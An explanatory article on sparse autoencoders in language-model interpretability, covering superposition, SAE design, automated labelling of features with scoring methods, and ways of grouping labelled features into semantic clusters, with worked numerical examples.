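# Sparse autoencoders for labelling language model features by semantic cluster

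## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, errors in code or the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model usually writes a short label for each feature, and some researchers then sort the labelled features into semantic clusters such as code, safety or multilingual text. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks.

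### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers revises that list before the model predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer takes its input from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

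A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes the vector hard to interpret one number at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether cats and cars shared a subtle visual property that would explain this, and found that the neuron's triggers were unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

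Neurons like these are called "polysemantic", and they make a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them represents 25 possible relationships. There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

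### The superposition hypothesis

SAEs are based on the idea that the meaningful units in a network are directions in activation space rather than single coordinates, and that a network has more of these directions than it has dimensions. Olah and colleagues (2020) called this packing of extra directions "superposition", and Elhage, Hume and colleagues developed it into a hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On their account, each concept has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present.

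A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles. For a fixed tolerance, the number grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, concepts stored along them interfere with one another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example with five directions spread evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, a measurement along one direction returns 1.31 instead of 1. A network can tolerate such errors if only a few concepts are present at once.

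*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with colour. Suppose a network stores amounts of red, green and blue in only two numbers, using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for red, (−1/2, √3/2) for green and (−1/2, −√3/2) for blue. Dark red (one third red and nothing else) and salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) are then both stored as (1/3, 0), so the network can't tell them apart. If each colour may use at most two of the three components, every point matches exactly one colour, but the network can no longer represent salmon or white, which need all three.

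The direct evidence in the 2022 paper comes from very small networks trained on artificial data. One network was trained to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, it stored only the two most important, using one dimension for each. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

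Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four concepts that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for the first concept only, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of the concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Minimizing the loss therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though the concepts never occur together. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including concepts that lie at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. There is also evidence that some concepts have a more complicated shape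 than a single direction. Superposition remains a working assumption behind SAEs.

### How the autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, the network's directions exist, but nobody has a list of them. An SAE tries to infer both the directions and their strengths from activation vectors alone, a problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to language models at about the same time as Bricken and colleagues. Bricken's group chose SAEs over more powerful algorithms partly because SAEs can handle billions of examples, and partly because a stronger method might find structure that the language model itself cannot read.

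An SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, with n numbers, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. A feature (some papers say "latent") is one unit of the SAE's middle layer. The vector z holds one activation for each feature, and most are zero. The number of features, called the dictionary width, is normally many times larger than n. Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of feature i. The second equation starts from a fixed vector, b_dec, and adds each active feature's decoder direction multiplied by that feature's activation.

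Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty on activity in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second encourages sparsity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Designs differ mainly in the function σ and the penalty. Early SAEs used ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below a threshold learned separately for each feature. An L1 penalty reduces the strength of every active feature as well as the number of active features, while TopK and JumpReLU largely separate which features are active from how strongly they activate.

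An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalise L0 directly and steer it towards a chosen target. They judge the reconstruction by the share of variance in the activation vectors that the SAE fails to explain, and by how much the language model's predictions worsen when x̂ replaces x. These two measures can disagree, because a reconstruction can be close to x and still omit something that later layers need.

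The standard loss has no term for meaning or for what the language model does next, although McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs with an extra term for the latter. Training doesn't require a feature to fire on one recognisable kind of text, so when one does, that is a finding about the feature.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a single layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. By May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

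### A worked example

An SAE built from the colour directions is small enough to run by hand. Its decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0) for red, d₂ = (−0.50, 0.87) for green and d₃ = (−0.50, −0.87) for blue. The encoder uses the same directions, and all offsets are zero. Mixing red at strength 1 with green at strength 0.8 gives the activation vector x = d₁ + 0.8 d₂ = (0.60, 0.69).

The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 0.60 for red, 0.30 for green and −0.90 for blue. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so only red and green are active and the L0 on this input is 2. The decoder returns 0.60 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ = (0.45, 0.26). The error is (0.15, 0.43), and its squared length is 0.21, a quarter of the 0.84 for x itself. The SAE activates the right two features, but both activations are too low because the red and green directions point partly against each other.

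Other settings treat the same input differently:

| Setting | Activations (red, green, blue) | Features active | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, zero offsets | 0.60, 0.30, 0 | 2 | 0.21 |
| TopK with K = 1, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 | 0.60, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Encoder weights scaled by 2/3, encoder offsets of 1 | 1.40, 1.20, 0.40 | 3 | 0 |

The last row rebuilds x perfectly, but its blue feature fires at 0.40 on a mixture that contains no blue. The middle row has the simplest description but leaves out the green in the mixture. With a penalty of λ for each active feature, the last row has the lowest loss when λ is below 0.21, and the middle row does when λ is above 0.27. Firing exactly the two features in the mixture gives the lowest loss only when λ is between those two values.

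Better encoder weights would reduce the error in the first row and could remove it for this one mixture, but they can't recover the right strengths for every two-colour mixture. To measure red correctly, the encoder would have to add a share of the second coordinate when red is mixed with green and subtract it when red is mixed with blue, and a single row of weights can do only one of these.

### Gemma Scope 2 and Neuronpedia

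Training dictionaries for every layer of a modern model takes a lot of compute, so most work on labels starts from public ones. The main collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has JumpReLU SAEs for every layer's attention output, MLP output (the MLP is the block of neurons that follows attention) and residual stream, with versions for the base models and the chat models. McDougall and colleagues made the chat versions by training the base dictionaries further on the chat models' own replies to users.

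Labelling studies mostly use dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 or 262,144 features, though the collection includes dictionaries of up to about a million features for the residual stream at four depths. Gemma 3 1B has activation vectors of 1,152 numbers, so the smallest of these dictionaries has about 14 features per dimension and a dictionary of 262,144 has about 228. Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends a width of 64k or 256k and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. These are practical recommendations, and McDougall and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed measure of SAE quality.

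Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, is the usual place to look up features. A feature's page shows the passages on which it fires most strongly, the output tokens it promotes and how often it fires, and includes a box for testing new text. Visitors can search more than 50 million entries by the wording of the labels or by running a passage through a model to see which features fire. The site hosts Gemma Scope 2 and dictionaries for Qwen, Llama, Olmo and other open models, and researchers can download labels in bulk.

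### Feature, label and cluster

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) follows the usual steps from feature to label to cluster. Chopra selected the Gemma Scope 2 features that fine-tuning had changed most, took their labels from Neuronpedia, and had a language model sort the labels into seven clusters. A claim such as "fine-tuning changed the safety features" depends on all three steps, and each can go wrong independently.

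The language model may not use a feature's direction at all. Levine asks whether an SAE recovers what the network uses or "imposes a new coordinate system" that only makes the activations easier to describe. Some theorems guarantee recovery of the true dictionary, but they require the true components to be exactly sparse and to occur in well-spread combinations, and Levine points out that the components of language-model activations tend to occur together. It is also hard to check directly whether an SAE has recovered the true features because, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, nobody knows what a language model's true features are.

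The label may be wrong even if the feature is real. Suppose a feature fires on the word "kill" in shell commands, where it means stopping a program. A labelling model given too few examples might write "references to killing", and a sorting model given only that label would file the feature under safety. Even with the correct label, "commands that stop a process", the sorting model could still misfile the feature. A wrong label can also lead to the right cluster. For example, a feature for loops in any programming language, mislabelled "Python loops", still ends up under code.

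A feature's cluster may not show what the model is doing when the feature fires. Chopra's safety cluster includes refusal phrases, legal disclaimers and harm-related content, which are quite different things for a model to process. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about the deception features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, noting that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying. For example, a deception feature that is correctly labelled and assigned to the safety cluster may be firing because the user pasted in a spy novel.

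## How does a feature get its label?

People can't examine every feature in a large dictionary by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels, a method called automated interpretation. A team at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 by using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and other groups soon applied the method to SAE features.

### The labelling pipeline

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source version called Delphi. It has four steps:

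1. Run a large body of text through the language model and its SAE, and record where each feature fires and how strongly. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text.
2. For each feature, choose some passages that activate it. Delphi takes 40 passages of 32 tokens each, marks the tokens on which the feature fired and lists the activations.
3. Give these passages to a labelling model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
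4. Give the description to a scoring model, together with a fresh mix of passages, and measure how well it can tell which of them activate the feature.

One feature fires in passages containing "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". The labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, described it as "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often a return or reversal.

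Some pipelines also show the labelling model passages that do not activate the feature. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) describes a method that gives the model ten random passages of each kind and prompts it for a property that only the activating ones share. The contrast helps to exclude properties that are merely common in the corpus.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels for a million features would cost $200. Testing that many labels with detection, one of the cheaper tests, would cost about $5,900. Many published labels have no test score.

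### A feature on Neuronpedia

On Neuronpedia, feature 4202 in a dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 small fires on a passage containing the words "A man walks out of a branch of". The passage alone could be the start of a news story about a bank, but OpenAI's o3 model labelled the feature "photo captions" based on the tokens it promotes, which o3 described as mostly photography terms.

Neuronpedia stores labels from several methods, which give the labelling model different evidence. Its *oai_token-act-pair* method, adapted from OpenAI's, provides only passages and activations. Its *np_max-act-logits* method, which produced the photo-caption label, provides 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. One feature can therefore have several labels, and a researcher who downloads labels in bulk needs to know which method produced each one.

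### What each choice changes

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly with labels written from passages across its whole range of activation. Labels from the strongest activations were short and specific. They were good at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but they often failed on passages that activate it weakly. Labels from the whole range scored higher on average, but some were too broad to be useful.

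*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar problem with features that fire in several languages. The passages that activated these features most strongly often came from only one or a few of those languages, so the labels left out the others. Anyone who searches the labels for multilingual features will miss some.

The corpus determines which features can get a label. In a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent never fired on Paulo and colleagues' sample of web text, but only 1 per cent never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data. Passage length matters too, because a labelling model given 32 tokens at a time can't identify a pattern that spans several paragraphs.

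Larger labelling models write better labels, but only up to a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little higher than those of Llama 3.1 70B, and both were about as good as a person's. Even capable models can give the same feature different labels. For feature 3553 in a Gemma 2B dictionary, Neuronpedia shows a passage that includes the journal title "Science of the Total Environment". GPT-4o mini labelled the feature "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations" and GPT-4o labelled it "names of places or locations", but neither label mentions journals or citations.

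In another case, two models labelled a feature that fires on the phrase "non-consecutively included" in a description of a medical study. One wrote "con" and the other wrote "science/tech". *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding labels that miss either a surface pattern, such as a word fragment, or a contextual one, such as topic or tone. The tool compares labels from three models and treats agreement as evidence that a label is right, though the researchers warn that the models may share biases.

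Sometimes the labelling model finds no pattern. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page includes an entry for Gemma 3 27B in which the stored "label" is hundreds of words of the labelling model's unfinished reasoning. The passages include "Point Lookout", "something has come upon us" and "wait for DIAG state", and the promoted tokens are mostly fragments of Arabic and other non-English scripts. (The entry comes from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input.)

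These methods write a single description for each feature. If a feature fires on two unrelated things, the description will either be vague or cover only one of them. PRISM (Kopf et al., 2025) groups a feature's activating passages by similarity and has a language model describe each group. A feature with several dissimilar descriptions is probably polysemantic and may belong in more than one cluster.

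### Four ways to score a label

Researchers commonly use four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared all four and found that the scores can change with the corpus or even the random draw of passages.

Simulation tests whether a label predicts how strongly a feature fires on each token. The scoring model reads the label and predicts an activation for every token, usually from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the actual activations a:

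r = Σ(pₜ − p̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(pₜ − p̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

The sums run over all tokens t, and p̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship between the predictions and the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, points out that simulation favours broad labels. If a feature fires on the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a scoring model that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

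Detection works on whole passages. The scoring model reads the label and decides whether each passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues report the share of correct answers. Van der Ben and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. If the answers are yes or no and the two groups are equal in size, both measures give the same result:

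detection score = ½ × (activating passages accepted / all activating passages + non-activating passages rejected / all non-activating passages)

Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect label gives 1.

Fuzzing works like detection, except that the scoring model receives passages with some tokens highlighted and classifies each by whether the highlighting fits the label. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score uses 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, with the correct tokens highlighted, and 100 non-activating passages with random tokens highlighted. It averages the success rates on the two sets, as in the formula for detection. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

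Purity measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly fit its label. A scoring model rates each passage 0 if the labelled concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. Researchers discard the passages rated 1 and rank the rest by activation, strongest first. For each passage rated 2, they calculate the share of passages rated 2 from the top of the list down to and including that passage. Purity is the average of these shares. If the ranked passages are rated 2, 2, 0 and 2, the shares are 1, 1 and ¾, and purity is about 0.92.

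Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well labels fitted particular passages. Fuzzing scores matched these ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### A worked detection score

Suppose a feature fires on commands that stop a running program. Of ten activating passages, five use the command "kill" and five use other commands with the same effect. Of ten non-activating passages, six contain unrelated commands, such as ones for copying files, and four are ordinary prose. The table shows how three labels might score. Recall is the share of activating passages that the scoring model accepts, and precision is the share of accepted passages that activate the feature.

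| Label | Activating passages accepted | Non-activating passages accepted | Precision | Recall | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "commands that stop a process" | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 90% | 0.95 |
| "the kill command" | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
| "computer commands" | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 63% | 100% | 0.70 |

The label "the kill command" scores ½ × (5/10 + 10/10) = 0.75. It is precise but too narrow, while "computer commands" is too broad. Their scores are nearly the same, so a detection score alone doesn't show what is wrong with a label.

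The result also depends on the test passages. If all ten non-activating passages were ordinary prose, "computer commands" would score 1.00 and beat the accurate label. If all ten activating passages used "kill", "the kill command" would also score 1.00. Van der Ben and colleagues test each label on the ten strongest passages and ten random non-activating ones. This common design can miss labels that are too broad or too narrow. Delphi avoids the second problem by drawing activating passages from the whole range of activation strengths, but Paulo and colleagues say the choice of non-activating passages still needs work.

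Testing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also makes labels look more precise than they are in ordinary text. Suppose the scoring model, given a label, accepts 90 per cent of activating passages and 10 per cent of the others, for a score of 0.90. If the feature fires in one of every 1,000 passages of ordinary text, the model will accept about 110 non-activating passages for every activating one.

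### What a feature does to the output

All four scores test a label against the text that activates a feature. A feature also changes what the model is likely to write next, and this gives researchers a second kind of evidence. The simplest way to get it is to apply the model's last step directly to the feature's decoder direction d:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U converts it into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest values in w. This calculation needs no text, but it leaves out anything later layers do with the feature. A slower method is to force the feature to a high activation while the model runs and record which logits change most. Changing a feature to influence the output is called steering.

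*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business and financial competition but promotes words about war. Together, the input and output descriptions point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A sorting model would probably file the feature under business if given only the input-based label, and under conflict if given only the output-based label.

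The researchers tested input-based and output-based labels on thousands of features and neurons from four models. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the feature according to its label. For the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one generated while steering the feature and two while steering other features, and picked the set that matched the label. Input-based labels usually did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

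They then read the two labels for each of 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, they described complementary aspects of the feature, as in the war example, and for another 23 per cent the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. The labels for the remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. All of these labels had passed both tests, so bad labelling is unlikely to explain all the differences.

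The table shows four features of Gemma 2 2B from Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels in the second column from passages alone. Other models wrote the labels in the last column and were also given the promoted tokens, so some of the differences between the labels may be due to the use of different models.

| Feature | Label from passages | Promoted tokens include | Label from passages and promoted tokens |
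|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, 1566 | references to the term "Golden", particularly in contexts related to awards and achievements | "rod", "retriever" | "Golden" followed by sports teams or awards |
| Layer 16, 1633 | sections related to system specifications and job details | colons, alone or with other punctuation | name, rank, or detail labels |
| Layer 16, 2279 | phrases related to positive qualities or experiences | "positives", "negatives", "(+)" | "positive" and related terms |
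| Layer 25, 1 | numeric values and references to measurements or levels | asterisks | asterisk marks |

The promoted tokens can show that a label is too narrow. According to Neuronpedia, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also working from passages, took feature 1566 to be about the Golden Gate. But the promoted tokens "rod" and "retriever" complete "goldenrod" and "golden retriever", which suggests that the feature responds to the word "golden" more generally. The tokens Neuronpedia lists for feature 2279 suggest that it concerns the terms "positive" and "negative", as in test results, more than pleasant experiences. All ten promoted tokens that Neuronpedia lists for feature 1633 contain a colon, so the feature may simply predict the colon after a heading such as "Name" or "Rank".

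A low detection score can mean that a feature is easier to describe by its output than by its input. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. Its input has no simple description, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6.

Promoted tokens can also help activate features that seem to be dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens they promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features and 9 per cent of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one token, so it is unclear how often these features would fire in ordinary writing.

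In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe features using only the model's weights. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's input token vectors to find which tokens should switch the feature on, and use its decoder direction to find the tokens it promotes. They also calculate how the feature affects attention in the next layer, where each token gathers information from earlier ones. A feature might change which earlier tokens a token draws on, or how strongly later tokens draw on it, without matching any recognisable group of words.

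To count features with a clear link to particular tokens, Liu and Deng checked whether each feature's top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24 per cent of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests on the output side. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which they set at the median values for one layer. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they then switched off some features that had passed and compared each with a feature that had failed the tests but had a similar-sized effect on the activation vector. Switching off the feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more in 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the layer.

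In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers had a clear link to output tokens, but many had one to input tokens. By the last layer, the pattern had reversed. One layer 2 feature has the label "references to the term 'Atlas' and its variations" on Neuronpedia, but it promotes tokens such as "GU", "ToProps" and "opup". This mismatch is no reason to reject the label in such an early layer.

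## How are labelled features grouped into semantic clusters?

To group features into semantic clusters, researchers have to decide how to measure similarity and how to handle features that fit no cluster or several. Some methods compare the features' labels, while others compare their decoder directions or the text on which they activate. The same dictionary can therefore produce very different clusters depending on the method.

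### Sorting labels into a fixed list

In the simplest method, a researcher writes a list of categories and asks a language model which one best fits each label. Chopra's study of fine-tuning used seven categories. Two features count as similar if their labels fit the same category. Because the list stays the same, the number of features in each category is easy to compare between models or layers.

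Features can only be sorted into categories on the list. If the list has no category for medicine, medical features go into the closest category, or into "other" if the researcher included it. Without an "other" category, every feature is assigned to a listed category even if it fits poorly, so full coverage doesn't show that the categories suit the dictionary. Categories can also overlap. A feature for legal disclaimers in French fits both multilingual text and safety, but the sorting model must assign it to one unless the researcher allows several.

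A mechanical rule can replace the language model if the categories are simple enough. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, sorted 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 small into four types: symbolic, alphabetic, numeric and mixed. For each feature, they took the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations and assigned the most common type among them. The rule needs no labels and gives the same answer every time, but it can only sort by spelling, so it couldn't distinguish a feature for refusals from a feature for recipes.

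### Forming groups without a list

A language model can also group the features itself. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) tested this as a baseline for their own method in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They gave the model the passages that activate each feature and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and described the passages in the prompt as the "gold standard" for interpretation. The model wrote a one-sentence caption for each feature, then grouped features with similar meanings.

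The prompt sets the number of clusters in advance, requires at least one feature in each, and tells the model to assign every feature to exactly one cluster ("Do not leave any feature behind"). The model therefore has to place a feature in a cluster even if it resembles no other feature, and has to choose a single cluster for a feature that belongs in two. If the researcher asks for five clusters, the model has to return five, even if the features fall naturally into two groups or twelve.

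Cao and colleagues applied the prompt to feature circuits, which are graphs of the features in different layers that influence a particular prediction. gpt-oss-120b sorted 50 features into five clusters. To test each cluster, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, described it from some of its members. Using its description, Llama then tried to pick out other members from an equal mix of members and outsiders, so guessing should score about 0.5. The clusters scored 0.58 for circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 0.65 for circuits in GPT-2, so many of them were hard to recognise from their descriptions.

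Scale is another problem. Circuits of 200 features no longer fit into the context window of gpt-oss-120b, and a dictionary of 16,384 features is about 80 times larger.

An embedding model can turn every label in a dictionary into a vector, placing labels with similar meanings close together. A researcher can then run a clustering algorithm on the vectors or search them. Jiang and colleagues search them by taking, for example, the 100 features whose labels are closest to a chosen phrase, and they can combine the results for several phrases. If the aim is to sort texts by news topic, a language model can suggest phrases such as "sports" and "politics".

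A feature can match several phrases, so this search doesn't limit it to one category. But the fixed cut-off returns 100 features whether the dictionary has ten relevant ones or a thousand. The search also compares only the wording of the labels. If two models have labelled a feature differently, the result depends on which label the researcher downloaded.

### Distance between decoder directions

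Other methods compare the features' decoder directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions dᵢ and dⱼ:

cos(i, j) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity between two features' directions is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two features with a high cosine similarity change the activation vector in nearly the same way, so later layers should respond to them similarly.

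In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, Team Steer used HDBSCAN to cluster the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The algorithm looks for regions where points are packed more densely than in their surroundings. It starts by requiring a high density and gradually lowers the requirement, keeping the groups that persist over a wide range of densities. It labels all other points as noise. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters.

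HDBSCAN classed more than 90 per cent of the features as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 small, the best layer had about 35 per cent of its features in clusters. "Noise" means only that a feature has no dense group of neighbours. Such a feature may still have a clear meaning, so counting the features in a cluster will miss any relevant ones classed as noise.

Many of the clusters that Team Steer inspected were easy to recognise. One in layer 0 of GPT-2 small contained 17 features for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. A cluster in layer 5 contained features for days of the week and one for the word "Yesterday". Another cluster in that layer contained features for different uses of the word "side", and a similar one covered "points" in the sense of percentages, scores and directions. The features in these last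 two clusters share a word more than a subject, so features with similar direction vectors do not always have a similar topic.

A cluster in layer 8 shows how grouping features can help to correct their labels. GPT-4o mini had labelled six of the cluster's eleven features with descriptions of cooking or baking. The other five had labels such as "punctuation or special characters" and "specific numerical values". When Team Steer obtained a single description for the whole group, it was about cooking, which suggests that the five features respond to punctuation and numbers in recipes. But a group description can hide exceptions, and some of the five may fire on punctuation in any kind of text.

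Many researchers show decoder directions on a two-dimensional map. UMAP, the usual program, finds each point's nearest neighbours and draws a layout that keeps neighbours together where possible. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), by the interpretability company Goodfire, includes an interactive UMAP map of SAE features from a middle layer of that model. Goodfire picked out clusters for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, programming, physics, the sounds and letters of words, and names. Features for special formatting tokens and for stock phrases in chat data, such as the knowledge cutoff date, appeared as isolated points or small, separate groups.

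Goodfire suggested that these features might lie apart because special tokens have unusually large activations, or because the model and the SAE had memorised text that occurs in every chat. It did not report which vectors it had mapped or how many features lay outside a recognisable group. A viewer can use the map to find candidate clusters but still has to decide where each one ends.

Surface properties such as word length can also hide relations in meaning. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of features whose differences point the same way. For example, one direction might lead from each country to its capital. Their first search in Gemma 2 2B found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activation vectors for pairs such as Austria and Vienna, or Switzerland and Bern. At layer 0, the words varied most by length. The pairs lined up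 much better after the researchers removed directions unrelated to meaning, but they did this using a dataset of word pairs already sorted by relation, which a researcher looking for unknown clusters would not have.

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared decoder directions with two other ways of grouping their 2,048 features. One used counts of the tokens near each feature's strong activations. The other turned those tokens into a graph, with links between tokens that appeared together, and compared the shapes of the graphs. They divided the features into ten clusters by each method and measured how well the clusters matched the four spelling types. Their measure, cluster purity, is the share of features that have the most common type in their cluster. (The purity score for labels is a different measure.)

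Clustering by token counts gave a purity of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for graphs and 0.75 for decoder directions. Token counts had an advantage because the researchers had also used tokens to assign the types. None of the decoder clusters had an alphabetic majority, and their purity on symbolic features matched their overall purity of 0.754. This is consistent with all ten clusters having a symbolic majority, in which case a single cluster containing all the features would have scored just as well. Purity scores should therefore be compared with the share of the most common type in the whole sample.

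### Features that fire together

Features about the same subject should often be active in the same texts, so co-activation methods group features that are often active together. This doesn't require labels, but it does require a corpus and a rule for when features count as active together.

Li and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, through the model and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens. A feature counted as active in a block if its activation rose above 1. For each pair of features, they calculated an affinity, and the measure that best matched the decoder geometry was the phi coefficient:

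φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √[nᵢ(N − nᵢ) nⱼ(N − nⱼ)]

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, m₀₀ the number in which neither fires, m₁₀ the number in which only i fires, and m₀₁ the number in which only j fires. Feature i fires in nᵢ of the N blocks and feature j in nⱼ. A value of 1 means the features always fire together, and 0 means they fire together as often as expected by chance.

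Suppose a feature for Python functions fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks, a feature for insecure code fires in 20, and both fire in 18. If the features fired independently, we would expect both to fire in only two blocks. Their phi coefficient is (18 × 898 − 82 × 2) / √(100 × 900 × 20 × 980) = 16,000 / 42,000, or about 0.38.

Li and colleagues also tried several other measures, including Jaccard similarity, which is the number of blocks where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does. Unlike the phi coefficient, Jaccard similarity can be high for unrelated features that fire in almost every block. If two unrelated features each fire in 900 of 1,000 blocks, they should both fire in about 810. Their phi coefficient is then about 0, but their Jaccard similarity is about 810 / 990, or 0.82.

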